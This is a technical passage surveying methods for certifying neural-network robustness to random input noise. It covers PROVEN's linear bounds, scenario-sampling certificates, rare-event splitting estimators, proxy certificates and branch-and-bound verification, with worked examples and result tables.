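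If the errors are independent, symmetric and no larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound as for the linear classifier, with μ in place of the margin. For positive μ, the failure probability is therefore at most exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)). This is 80% for the example's two inputs, which is too high to be useful, but the bound is much more informative with hundreds of inputs. PROVEN's main results are based on this inequality.

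If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, then a·n is Gaussian with variance σ_L² = aΣaᵀ, and the failure probability of gᴸ is Φ(−μ/σ_L). Correlation between pixels affects this probability through σ_L. With 784 weights equal to 1 and a standard deviation of σ per pixel, independent noise gives σ_L = 28σ, while noise that shifts all pixels by the same amount gives σ_L = 784σ. If half the weights are −1 instead, the common shift cancels.

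PROVEN finds the largest certified ε by bisection. It reruns the verifier for each candidate ε, because a larger ball widens the ranges in the first step and so changes both a and b. A certificate for one ε also covers the same noise scaled down, since gᴸ remains valid in the smaller ball. PROVEN adds only a few bisection steps to the worst-case calculation.

### Certified radii in the experiments

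The main experiments use handwritten digits from MNIST (784 pixels) and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates), with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. In the preprint, Weng and colleagues averaged the certified radii over 10 random test images. The table gives their results for fully connected ReLU networks under independent, symmetric, bounded noise. All radii use CROWN's adaptive lines, and the last column gives the gain with Fast-Lin's bounds instead.

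| Network (layers × neurons) | Worst-case ε | PROVEN ε, η = 0.0001 | PROVEN ε, η = 0.95 | Gain at η = 0.0001 | Gain with Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76.1% | 23.0% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 47.1% | 8.2% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 15.8% | 1.6% |
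| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% | 1.6% |

The gains are stable despite the small sample of ten images. When Weng and colleagues repeated the selection 100 times, the gain for the four-layer network averaged 33.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

The ICML version adds convolutional networks and compares PROVEN with CNN-Cert, using 100 images in most comparisons. PROVEN's largest gain for bounded noise is 3.5 times. The gains for Gaussian noise are larger, but they depend on an assumption about the ball that fails for independent noise, as explained below.

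| Network | Worst-case ε | Bounded noise, η = 0.0001 | Gaussian noise as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2-layer, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 (3.5 times) | 0.2009 (5.4 times) |
| MNIST, 3-layer, arctan | 0.0287 | 0.0551 (1.9 times) | 0.0641 (2.2 times) |
| MNIST, 2-layer, ReLU | 0.0457 | 0.0637 (1.4 times) | 0.0698 (1.5 times) |
| MNIST, residual network, ReLU | 0.0175 | 0.0183 (1.04 times) | 0.0187 (1.07 times) |
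| CIFAR-10, 5-layer, ReLU | 0.0040 | 0.0047 (1.2 times) | 0.0047 (1.2 times) |
| MNIST, 2-layer, tanh, trained against attacks | 0.1280 | 0.3745 (2.9 times) | 0.8897 (7.0 times) |

The sevenfold gain has little practical meaning. Pixel values span a range of only 1, so noise of size 0.89 would push most pixels outside it. A camera or file format would clip those values, and the clipped noise would be neither Gaussian nor symmetric.

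Weng and colleagues tested both independent and correlated Gaussian noise, and the radii differed by at most 0.2%. The radius of the two-layer arctan network responds clearly to the spread of the noise, so the correlations must have hardly changed σ_L for that network. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly correlated noise, such as a change in overall brightness, would affect the radii.

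### Why the gain shrinks with depth

Allowing a failure probability of 95% instead of 0.01% barely increases the radii in the first table. The radius for the four-layer network grows by half a percent, whereas Hoeffding's formula would make the radius for a linear classifier 13.4 times larger under the same change.

The reason is that μ falls as the ball grows. The lines that replace a ReLU must hold for every input in the ball, including corners that random noise practically never reaches. For example, if a unit's weights on 784 pixels all equal 1, its range must allow for a change of 784ε, although uniform noise typically changes it by about 16ε. As the range widens, the upper line rises above the ReLU even at the clean input, where the unit's value is known exactly. The next layer starts from these looser bounds and adds its own error, so the error accumulates with depth. PROVEN uses the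 noise distribution only after these bounds have been computed for the whole network.

The small network shows the effect for uniform noise and CROWN's lines. The true margin at the clean input is 6 in every row.

| ε | μ, the lower function at the clean input | True failure probability | Certified η, by convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| 0.6 | −1.8 | 10.3% | None below 50% |

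Once μ is negative, symmetric noise makes the lower function fail at least half the time, however small the noise's variance. The radius at which μ reaches zero is therefore an upper limit for every certificate with η below 0.5. The radii in the η = 0.95 column of the first table are just below this limit, because Hoeffding's inequality still requires a slightly positive μ. So at η = 0.0001, PROVEN already certifies nearly the largest radius its lower function allows, and a more accurate calculation of the probability could add only half a percent to the four-layer network's radius.

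Weng and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have looser linear bounds and also more variance. Their results support the first explanation much better, since a radius limited by variance would respond to η. The comparison with Fast-Lin also supports it, because CROWN's better lines increase the worst-case radius of the two-layer MNIST network by only 9% but PROVEN's radius by 56%.

In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) reached the same conclusion by running PROVEN on linear classifiers, for which the enclosure is exact. On these classifiers, PROVEN's radii came much closer to those of their own sampling method, which avoids linear bounds. Marzari and colleagues keep the linear bounds but estimate the range of each hidden unit from samples, which also gives larger radii.

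The loose enclosure also makes the baseline radius too small. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, Fast-Lin's worst-case radius was between a third and a half of the true one. A PROVEN radius 1.3 or 1.8 times the certified worst-case radius may therefore still lie inside the true worst-case radius, where no perturbation can change the prediction. Some of the reported gain may come from the verifier's loose bounds, which a complete method could tighten without allowing any failures.

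### How often random noise changed the prediction

Weng and colleagues also tested whether random noise can fool these networks. They added noise to every pixel of 100 correctly classified images. The noise was either uniform between −ε and ε, or equally likely to be −ε or ε, which they call Bernoulli noise.

| Network | ε | Images misclassified, uniform | Images misclassified, Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
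| MNIST, 2-layer, ReLU | 0.20 | 15% | 65% |
| MNIST, 2-layer, sigmoid | 0.25 | 92% | 100% |
| MNIST, 3-layer, ReLU | 0.20 | 53% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer, ReLU | 0.02 | 17% | 28% |

These percentages appear to count the images for which at least one noise sample caused a misclassification, so they are not failure probabilities. The test drew up to 300,000 samples. Even if the 100 images shared that total, each would have had up to 3,000. With 3,000 samples, an image with a failure probability of 0.001 would count as misclassified 95% of the time. A rate of 100% means that random search can find harmful noise for every image, which is compatible with a very small η.

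Bernoulli noise does more damage because its variance is three times that of uniform noise. Some results are hard to explain, such as a two-layer tanh network misclassifying 91% of the images under uniform noise at ε = 0.25 but only 35% at ε = 0.30. The number of samples or the choice of images may have differed between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

The tests also indicate how far the certified radii fall below the noise levels that change predictions. For the two-layer ReLU network, the average certified radius for bounded noise is 0.064. Thousands of draws of uniform noise at three times that size did not change the prediction for 85% of the images.

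### Gaussian noise leaves the ball

The theorem requires the noise to stay inside the ball, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the distribution would lie within the ball. This "3σ rule" is correct for a single coordinate, but an image is inside an ℓ∞ ball only if every pixel is within range. For 784 independent pixels, the probability of that is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.02%.

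On the other 88% of draws for a digit, gᴸ may lie above the true margin, so its sign proves nothing. What remains valid is

P[g(X) > 0] ≥ P[gᴸ(X) > 0] − P[X is outside the ball].

With the published figures, the right-hand side is 0.9999 − 0.88, so the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same for at least about 12% of noise draws. The actual fraction may be far higher.

One fix is to use a wider ball and count draws outside it as failures. Suppose a total η of 0.0001 is split equally between noise that leaves the ball and failures of gᴸ inside it. The ball must then extend to 5.4σ for 784 independent pixels, and this multiple grows slowly with image size, reaching 5.6σ for 3,072 coordinates. *BaB-prob* uses the same idea for unbounded noise, computing its linear bounds over a region that contains the noise with a chosen high probability.

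The ceiling on ε hardly changes, so the wider multiple reduces the certified standard deviation almost in proportion, to about 3/5.4, or 56%, of the published value. PROVEN keeps roughly the gain it had before when compared with the fair baseline, a worst-case certificate for a ball that contains the noise with probability 0.9999.

Using an ℓ2 ball instead of an ℓ∞ ball helps more. For 784 pixels, an ℓ2 ball of radius 30.7σ contains the noise in all but one draw in 10,000. It also excludes the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5.4σ, which are about 151σ from the centre, so the ranges of the hidden units are narrower. Zhang and colleagues report average worst-case radii of 0.00997 in ℓ∞ and 0.228 in ℓ2 for the four-layer MNIST network. Combined with PROVEN's results for that network, these radii imply the following approximate limits on σ for independent Gaussian noise and η = 0.0001.

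| Method | Ball | Largest σ | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN with the 3σ rule | ℓ∞, 3σ | 0.0044 | No |
| Worst-case certificate | ℓ∞, 5.3σ | 0.0019 | Yes |
| PROVEN with the wider ball | ℓ∞, 5.4σ | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Worst-case certificate | ℓ2, 30.7σ | 0.0074 | Yes |

For this network, an ordinary worst-case certificate in the ℓ2 norm covers three times as much Gaussian noise as the repaired ℓ∞ version of PROVEN. PROVEN's theorem also holds for ℓ2 balls, and applying it to the ℓ2 certificate should raise the limit further, because gᴸ would then have to withstand only typical noise rather than the worst point in the ball.

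The other repair is to change the noise model by restricting the Gaussian noise to draws in which every pixel stays within 3σ. An inequality that Šidák proved in 1967 implies that this restriction cannot raise the failure probability of gᴸ, even when the pixels are correlated. The published Gaussian radii are therefore valid for the truncated noise, with η = 0.0001. However, the certificate no longer covers a source with ordinary Gaussian tails. Truncation reduces each pixel's standard deviation by only 1.3%, but it excludes 88% of the noisy digits that an untruncated source would produce.

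Later verifiers often assume such limits. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) requires input distributions with bounded support and describes this as natural because the inputs to neural networks are bounded. Stored pixel values are bounded, but the guarantee applies to a noise model only if that model respects the same bounds.

### One rival class at a time

Each PROVEN certificate compares the predicted class with only one other class. To certify the prediction itself, we can split η equally among the nine other classes. This reduces a linear classifier's Hoeffding radius by about 10% at η = 0.0001. It has almost no effect on the deeper networks' radii, because they barely depend on η.

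The choice of rival matters more. The radius for a prediction is the smallest of its radii against the nine rivals, and a random rival usually gives a larger radius than the closest one. PROVEN's tables probably use random rivals. Their average worst-case radius over 100 images for the four-layer MNIST network is 0.00997, exactly the figure that Zhang and colleagues obtained with random rivals. Radii that hold against all nine rivals would be smaller.

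Under the theorem, the "99.99%" in the tables is a share of the noise draws for one image, one rival class and one noise distribution of size ε. Weng and colleagues write at one point that "at least 99.99% of the ε computed" is a certified lower bound, which reads as if the figure were a share of the radius or of a set of radii.

Their description of the experiments also limits the bounded noise to the worst-case radius, where the prediction can never fail, so a probabilistic certificate would be pointless. The theorem's corollary and the conference slides of Weng and colleagues instead scale the noise with the candidate ε. Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments on linear classifiers fit this second reading, because the PROVEN radius grew by a factor of 2.23 between η = 0.001 and η = 0.25, as Hoeffding's formula predicts for noise that fills the ball.

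## Certifying from random samples

An engineer who can simulate the noise can run the network on many noisy copies of an image and see how often the prediction changes, without needing PROVEN's linear bounds. Anderson and Sojoudi turned this test into a certificate that works for any network and any noise distribution. The certificate's drawback is its sampling error δ.

### The smallest margin in the sample

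For a chosen η and δ, the method has three steps.

1. Draw N independent noisy inputs from the noise distribution.
2. Run the network on each of them and record the margin.
3. If the smallest margin is zero or more, certify that the failure probability is at most η.

If the true failure probability is above η, the chance of issuing the certificate anyway is at most δ, provided that

N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

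With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, this takes 25,026 samples. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the image, and it grows slowly as δ shrinks, less than doubling when δ is reduced to 10⁻¹⁰.

The formula comes from scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering. Anderson and Sojoudi start from the problem of finding the largest r such that the margin is at least r with probability 1 − η. Constraints on a probability are usually hard to handle, so the scenario approach replaces this one with N ordinary constraints, one for each sampled margin. The largest r that satisfies them all is the smallest margin in the sample. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) show how many samples to draw for convex problems of this kind with p unknowns. Here p = 1, because r is the only unknown.

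With a single unknown, a shorter argument gives a better number. Suppose that the noise changes the prediction with probability greater than η. Each draw then leaves it unchanged with probability less than 1 − η, and all N independent draws do so with probability less than (1 − η)^N. It is therefore enough that

(1 − η)^N ≤ δ,

which takes 11,508 samples in the example, less than half as many.

Sampling also avoids several of PROVEN's difficulties. The noise can be correlated, clipped or unbounded, because the proof uses no ball. One run of the network scores every class, so an engineer can record the smallest of the nine margins for each noisy digit and certify the prediction against all nine other classes at once, without splitting η.

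### Locating the outputs as well

The general theorem becomes useful when the samples have to determine more than one number. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, look for a region that contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − η and lies within a given safe set. Because they fit the region to the same samples that test it, the short argument no longer applies, and the sample count is

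N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + p),

where p is the number of parameters that describe the region. In one example, a network has two outputs and the region is an ellipse with a fixed shape. Its centre has two coordinates and its size is one more number, so p = 3. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, 291 samples are enough.

A second example shows why it helps to locate the outputs and certify their safety in one step. The outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. The smallest circle around the triangle has its centre at (1, 0) and radius 1. It extends down to −1, outside the safe set, so it can't be used to certify safety. A larger circle with its centre at (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25 also covers the triangle and stays within the safe set. Anderson and Sojoudi find circles like the larger one by maximising the distance to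 the unsafe outputs, with only a small penalty on the circle's size.

### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no failures rejects many networks that meet the requirement. A network with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half of what η = 0.001 permits, has only a 0.3% chance of getting through 11,508 draws without a failure. To have an even chance of passing, a network must have a failure probability of about 0.00006.

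Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals allow certification even when some draws fail. If k of N draws fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is the value at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. The engineer issues the certificate if this limit is at most η. With the 25,026 samples from Anderson and Sojoudi's formula, the engineer could still certify η = 0.001 after six failures. The network with a true failure probability of 0.0005 has an even chance of passing a test that uses about 62,000 draws and allows up to 31 failures.

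The engineer must choose N before looking at the results, because sampling until the limit falls below η means running many tests, each with its own chance of a false certificate.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua et al., 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that can stop sampling early without losing the guarantee. It first runs tests that need few samples but can only detect failure rates far above or far below the threshold, and moves to finer tests if these are inconclusive. It allows each test an error probability of δ divided by the largest number of tests it could need, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.001 and δ = 0.01. A direct estimate would take more than 55 million samples, but if the true failure rate is 0.3, PROVERO rejects the network after 4,246.

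Baluta and colleagues set both the threshold and the tolerance to 0.001 in their experiments, so a "yes" from PROVERO certifies the sum of the two, η = 0.002.

### The comparison with PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with PROVEN on fully connected MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and four activation functions. They used uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, a random rival class and δ = 0.00001, and averaged the radii over ten images. The table gives some of their results for η = 0.001.

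| Network (layers × neurons) | PROVEN ε | Sampled ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 × 20 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 7.2 |
| ReLU, 2 × 1,024 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 11 |
| ReLU, 3 × 1,024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 18 |
| ReLU, 4 × 1,024 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 44 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 1,024 | 0.022 | 0.384 | 18 |
| Arctan, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0083 | 0.413 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0075 | 0.473 | 64 |

The paper reports that the radius increases by 620% to 4,300% for ReLU networks, and it describes the largest increase as "nearly 50 times". An increase of 4,300% multiplies the radius by 44. The tanh network has a larger ratio than any of the ReLU networks.

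The sampled radius for the large ReLU networks hardly changes between two and four layers, while PROVEN's radius falls by a factor of four. The deeper networks are therefore not much more sensitive to this noise, and the ratio of the sampled radius to PROVEN's grows because PROVEN's bounds get looser.

Sampling took longer at smaller η, while PROVEN does the same computation for every η. For the four-layer ReLU network on a laptop, sampling took 535 seconds at η = 0.001 and PROVEN took 67. At η = 0.25, sampling took 1.5 seconds and PROVEN took 55.

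As a check, Anderson and Sojoudi drew more than 48,000 new noisy inputs for each ReLU network at the certified radius. At most 0.006% of them changed the prediction at η = 0.001, and at most 0.3% did at η = 0.25. The certificates were therefore correct but very conservative, as expected from a test that allows no failures.

The large radii have two limitations. First, noise of up to 0.57, like the largest Gaussian noise in PROVEN's results, pushes many pixels out of their valid range. Clipping would be easy to simulate, but the certificate would then cover the clipped noise instead. Second, a certificate from samples covers only the distribution they came from, whereas PROVEN's covers all independent, symmetric noise up to ε. Even halving the size of uniform noise requires a new test. In 784 dimensions, the smaller and larger noise almost never land in the same region, so samples of one contain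 practically no information about the other.

### Why the methods nearly agree on linear classifiers

Part of the ratio in the table could come from the difference in assumptions, since sampling uses the fact that the noise is uniform. The experiment on linear classifiers measures that part, because PROVEN's linear bounds are exact there. Anderson and Sojoudi used random weights and between 50 and 1,000 inputs, and ran their method 30 times on each classifier. The sampled radii were only 1.14 to 1.67 times as large as PROVEN's.

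The known noise distribution accounts for nearly all of this remaining gap. At η = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 3.72 ε‖w‖₂. If one treats the summed noise as Gaussian, the sampling test passes about half the time at a margin of 4.03 standard deviations. The standard deviation for uniform noise is ε‖w‖₂/√3, so this margin is 2.33 ε‖w‖₂. The predicted ratio is 3.72/2.33, or 1.60. The same calculation works for the other values of η.

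| η | Predicted ratio | Measured ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.60 | 1.57 to 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.34 to 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.14 to 1.21 |

For the neural networks, knowing that the noise is uniform can therefore explain a factor of perhaps 1.6 in the 7-fold to 64-fold difference. The rest comes from the linear bounds.

### Searching for the largest radius

The theorem covers one noise level that the engineer chooses in advance. To find the largest certifiable radius, Anderson and Sojoudi use bisection, with new samples but the same δ at every step. Each step that tests too large a radius could pass it by mistake, so after 20 steps the total chance of error could be as high as 20δ, or 0.0002 in their experiments.

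Dividing δ by the number of steps restores the guarantee with a modest increase in samples. For 20 steps and η = 0.001, the short argument then requires 14,502 samples per step instead of 11,508. The same division works for a batch of images if their certificates must all hold at once.

Another solution is to write down a list of radii, test them from the smallest upwards and stop at the first one that does not pass. The engineer can report a false radius only if the first radius on the list whose failure probability exceeds η passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so δ does not have to be divided among the radii.

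### Very small failure probabilities

The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/η. Certifying a failure probability η of one in a billion with δ = 0.00001 takes 11.5 billion samples with no failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5 million samples took about an hour on an image network with 2 million parameters. At that speed, the certificate for one image and one noise level would take 96 days.

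Estimating the probability accurately takes even more runs than bounding it. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures such as successful attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules, reports that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs.

Webb and colleagues avoid most of this sampling with multi-level splitting, a method that physicists developed around 1950 to simulate particles passing through a shield. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, noise that pushes the margin from 9 to below 0 must also push it below intermediate levels such as 6 and 3. The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of these steps, so nine steps with probability 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs.

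1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and keep the tenth with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps and reject any step that takes its margin above the level. A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed like the original noise below that level.
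4. Repeat with the new copies until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 90 million runs of the network in this way.

The splitting algorithm was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact verifier had already determined that 172 of 500 statements about this network had violations. Splitting found a violation in all 172 cases, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took about three minutes with 10 billion draws and missed the eight rarest violations. Neither method reported a violation where none existed.

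### Which rare-event methods carry a proof

When splitting finds a failure, that input proves that failures exist, but a small estimate does not prove that they are rare. The estimate is unbiased if the copies at each level are perfect independent samples and the margin has a continuous distribution. In practice, the copies start from a few survivors and move a limited number of steps. If the failures lie in a pocket surrounded by inputs with large margins, the copies may all move towards another region and never reach the pocket. The algorithm also stops and returns zero when its estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, because otherwise it would never stop on a network that cannot fail.

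Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, came closer to a certificate. They keep a small set of noisy inputs and replace only the one with the largest margin at each step. Under perfect sampling, the logarithm of the probability then falls by random amounts with a known distribution, whatever the network, so they can calculate how many steps without a failure are enough to certify η with sampling error δ. For η = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.001, a set of two inputs needs 69 steps. With about 50 random moves per step, that takes about 3,500 runs of the network, compared with 69 billion for plain sampling. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/η.

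The guarantee is exact only if the sampling is perfect. Tit and colleagues proved that the distribution produced by real random moves approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves per step increases. They set that number with a practical rule based on how many moves the algorithm rejects, so the actual δ of a finite run is unknown. Plain sampling avoids this problem because independent draws are easy to produce.

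Tit, Furon and Rousset later used the network's gradients to steer the moves towards failures in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023). They proved that their estimator is unbiased and converges to the true probability as the number of samples grows. On a linear test problem where the failure probability is known to be 10⁻¹², it was clearly more accurate than methods without gradients for the same amount of computation.

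An unbiased estimate of the failure probability can still be too low, so it does not give an upper bound. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, a million plain draws give an estimate of zero 99.9% of the time. The rare runs that find a failure give an estimate a thousand times too high, which makes the average correct. Tit and colleagues note that rare-event estimates in general tend to be too low.

This matters in safety tests, where an underestimate can hide a real failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ with a scoring rule that penalises both overestimates and underestimates. The score helps to choose between estimators, but it does not certify any one estimate. For now, an engineer who needs a proof at 10⁻⁹ must take billions of independent draws or use a method that analyses the network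 itself.

### Averages over a data set

All these methods test one clean input at a time, but *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) measures a network's error over a whole data set. It adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, computes the mean squared error, and repeats this to find the level that the error stays below in 95% of repetitions. Plotting this level against the amount of noise gives a "robustness curve". For a digit classifier with noise on every pixel, the error doubled when the noise reached about 0.15 of each pixel's normal variation.

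The measure takes little computation and requires no access to the network's internals, but it does not replace a certificate. The average error can be the same whether noise always makes the network misclassify the same 1% of images or makes it misclassify every image 1% of the time.

Their ranking of data sets also needs careful reading, because it compares only the shapes of the curves after rescaling their heights. A model of cancer deaths ranks first, although its error doubles at a noise level of 0.05, sooner than any other model's. The heart-disease model ranks fourth of five, although its error does not double even at a noise level of 1.

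### Proxy certificates

Sampling over inputs can also reduce the computation needed for worst-case certificates. Randomised smoothing typically runs the network thousands of times per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of these runs with a quick check called a proxy certificate. The check runs the network once on a noisy copy of the image and accepts the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold.

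To set the threshold, they take 200 to 500 unlabelled images and run the full smoothing certificate on each. Only the images that it cannot certify are at risk of a false approval, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves those images. This guarantees that, on average, the proxy approves a changed prediction for at most 5% of future images, even if an attacker perturbs each one in the worst possible way within an ℓ2 radius r.

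The calibration images are clean, so the threshold must be stricter than 5% to leave room for the attacker. For Gaussian noise, the stricter level is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5, and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The last value would require about 1,200 calibration images, which is why the single-sample proxy has no results at that radius.

The table shows their results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet at r = 0.14.

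| Method | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

The proxy takes one run, and the other 50 are for the majority vote that determines the label. The combined method approves 2.29 percentage points more of the images than smoothing does, and the proxy approved these extra images without a valid certificate.

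The 5% is a share of all images, including those that the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee, and the share may be higher for some classes. The guarantee also assumes that the clean images come from the same source as the calibration images. It therefore covers attackers who choose the perturbation but not the image. Someone who keeps submitting the few images on which the proxy is wrong can succeed much more often than 5% of the time.

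## Complete verification by splitting the problem

A verifier that analyses the network itself can bound the failure probability from above and below without sampling error. If the upper bound is at most η, the certificate holds, and if the lower bound exceeds η, no certificate is possible. When η lies between the two, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases, bound each one more tightly and add up the results. This technique, called branch and bound, is also how complete verifiers answer worst-case questions.

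Probabilities make the task harder. A single harmful input refutes a worst-case certificate, but a probabilistic certificate depends on the total probability of all harmful inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the probabilistic problem is #P-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and even deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete.

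Earlier analytical methods, such as PROVEN, compute their bounds once and stop. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) also does this. It starts from an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability 1 − η, and replaces each ReLU y = max(0, x) with conditions that it satisfies, such as y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y² = xy. A semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, then finds a second ellipsoid that contains the outputs for all inputs in the first. If the second ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the failure probability is at most η.

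The method needs only the mean and covariance of the noise, because Chebyshev's inequality can supply the first ellipsoid. In high dimensions, however, this ellipsoid is much larger than one for noise known to be Gaussian. For 784 independent pixels and η = 0.05, its radius is 125 standard deviations instead of 29. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and at most 50 neurons. In *BaB-prob*'s experiments, the semidefinite method ran out of memory on every image network.

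### An example with two ReLUs

Suppose that the noise on two inputs, n₁ and n₂, is independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and that the margin is

g = 1.6 − ReLU(n₁ + n₂) − ReLU(n₁ − n₂).

Without noise, the margin is 1.6. With noise, it is zero or negative in the strip n₁ ≥ 0.8, which has probability 10%, and in two small triangles beside the strip, which have probability 0.5% each. The true failure probability is therefore 11%.

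The value that enters each ReLU ranges from −2 to 2. Linear bound propagation places the ReLU of z between the lines z and z/2 + 1, which gives

−0.4 − n₁ ≤ g ≤ 1.6 − 2n₁.

The lower function fails when n₁ ≥ −0.4, which has probability 70%, and the upper function fails when n₁ ≥ 0.8, which has probability 10%. The failure probability is therefore between 10% and 70%. If the requirement is η = 0.15, these bounds do not determine whether it is met.

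### Splitting the inputs

PV, the verifier of Boetius and colleagues, divides the input space into boxes. It repeats four steps.

1. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the margin on each of them by linear bound propagation.
3. If the margin is positive throughout a box, add the box's probability to the safe total. If it is negative throughout, add it to the failure total.
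4. Cut every other box in two along one of the inputs.

At any moment, the failure probability is at least the failure total and at most 1 minus the safe total. The next table applies this idea to the example, assuming that the verifier finds the exact range of the margin on each box and cuts every undecided box into four equal squares.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Failure probability at least | Failure probability at most |
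|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 10 | 0 | 15.6% |
| 1/8 | 20 | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| 1/16 | 38 | 10.0% | 13.7% |

Boxes of side 1/8 are small enough to certify η = 0.15 and to prove that no certificate exists for η = 0.05.

PV needs a formula for the probability that the input falls in a box, which is easy to find when the inputs are independent. It handles correlated Gaussian noise by adding a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent noise into correlated noise. For unbounded noise, PV cuts the infinite range at points that move further and further out and counts the remaining tail as undecided. This avoids PROVEN's error of ignoring Gaussian draws outside the ball.

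Boetius and colleagues proved that PV is sound, although the proof ignores rounding errors in the computed probabilities. They also proved that PV is complete if the failure probability does not equal η exactly, the margin has zero probability of being exactly zero, and PV keeps cutting along every input. Their fastest rule for choosing which input to cut does not guarantee the last condition, but performance was similar when PV cut the longest side at regular intervals.

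They tested PV on networks from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which also appear in the verification competition. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The table shows PV's bounds on the share of uniformly distributed inputs that violate one of the benchmark's safety requirements.

| Network | Exact value | Time for exact value | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour |
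|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

The exact values come from another tool, which ran on faster hardware than PV's desktop computer without a graphics processor. On a second ACAS Xu task, in which only two of the five inputs varied, PV took 21 seconds on average, and the earlier verifier SpaceScanner took 33 minutes.

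PV slows down sharply as the number of inputs grows. On a set of networks that predict income from census data, it finished within 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can instead split on whether a neuron is active. The neuron's ReLU is then linear in each branch, so its approximation error disappears.

In the example, splitting on the first ReLU creates an active branch, where n₁ + n₂ ≥ 0, and an inactive branch, where n₁ + n₂ < 0. The active branch contributes between 9.5% and 28.7% to the failure probability, and the inactive branch contributes between 1% and 4%. The active branch has the wider range, so the verifier splits it next.

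| Splits so far | Failure probability at least | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 70% |
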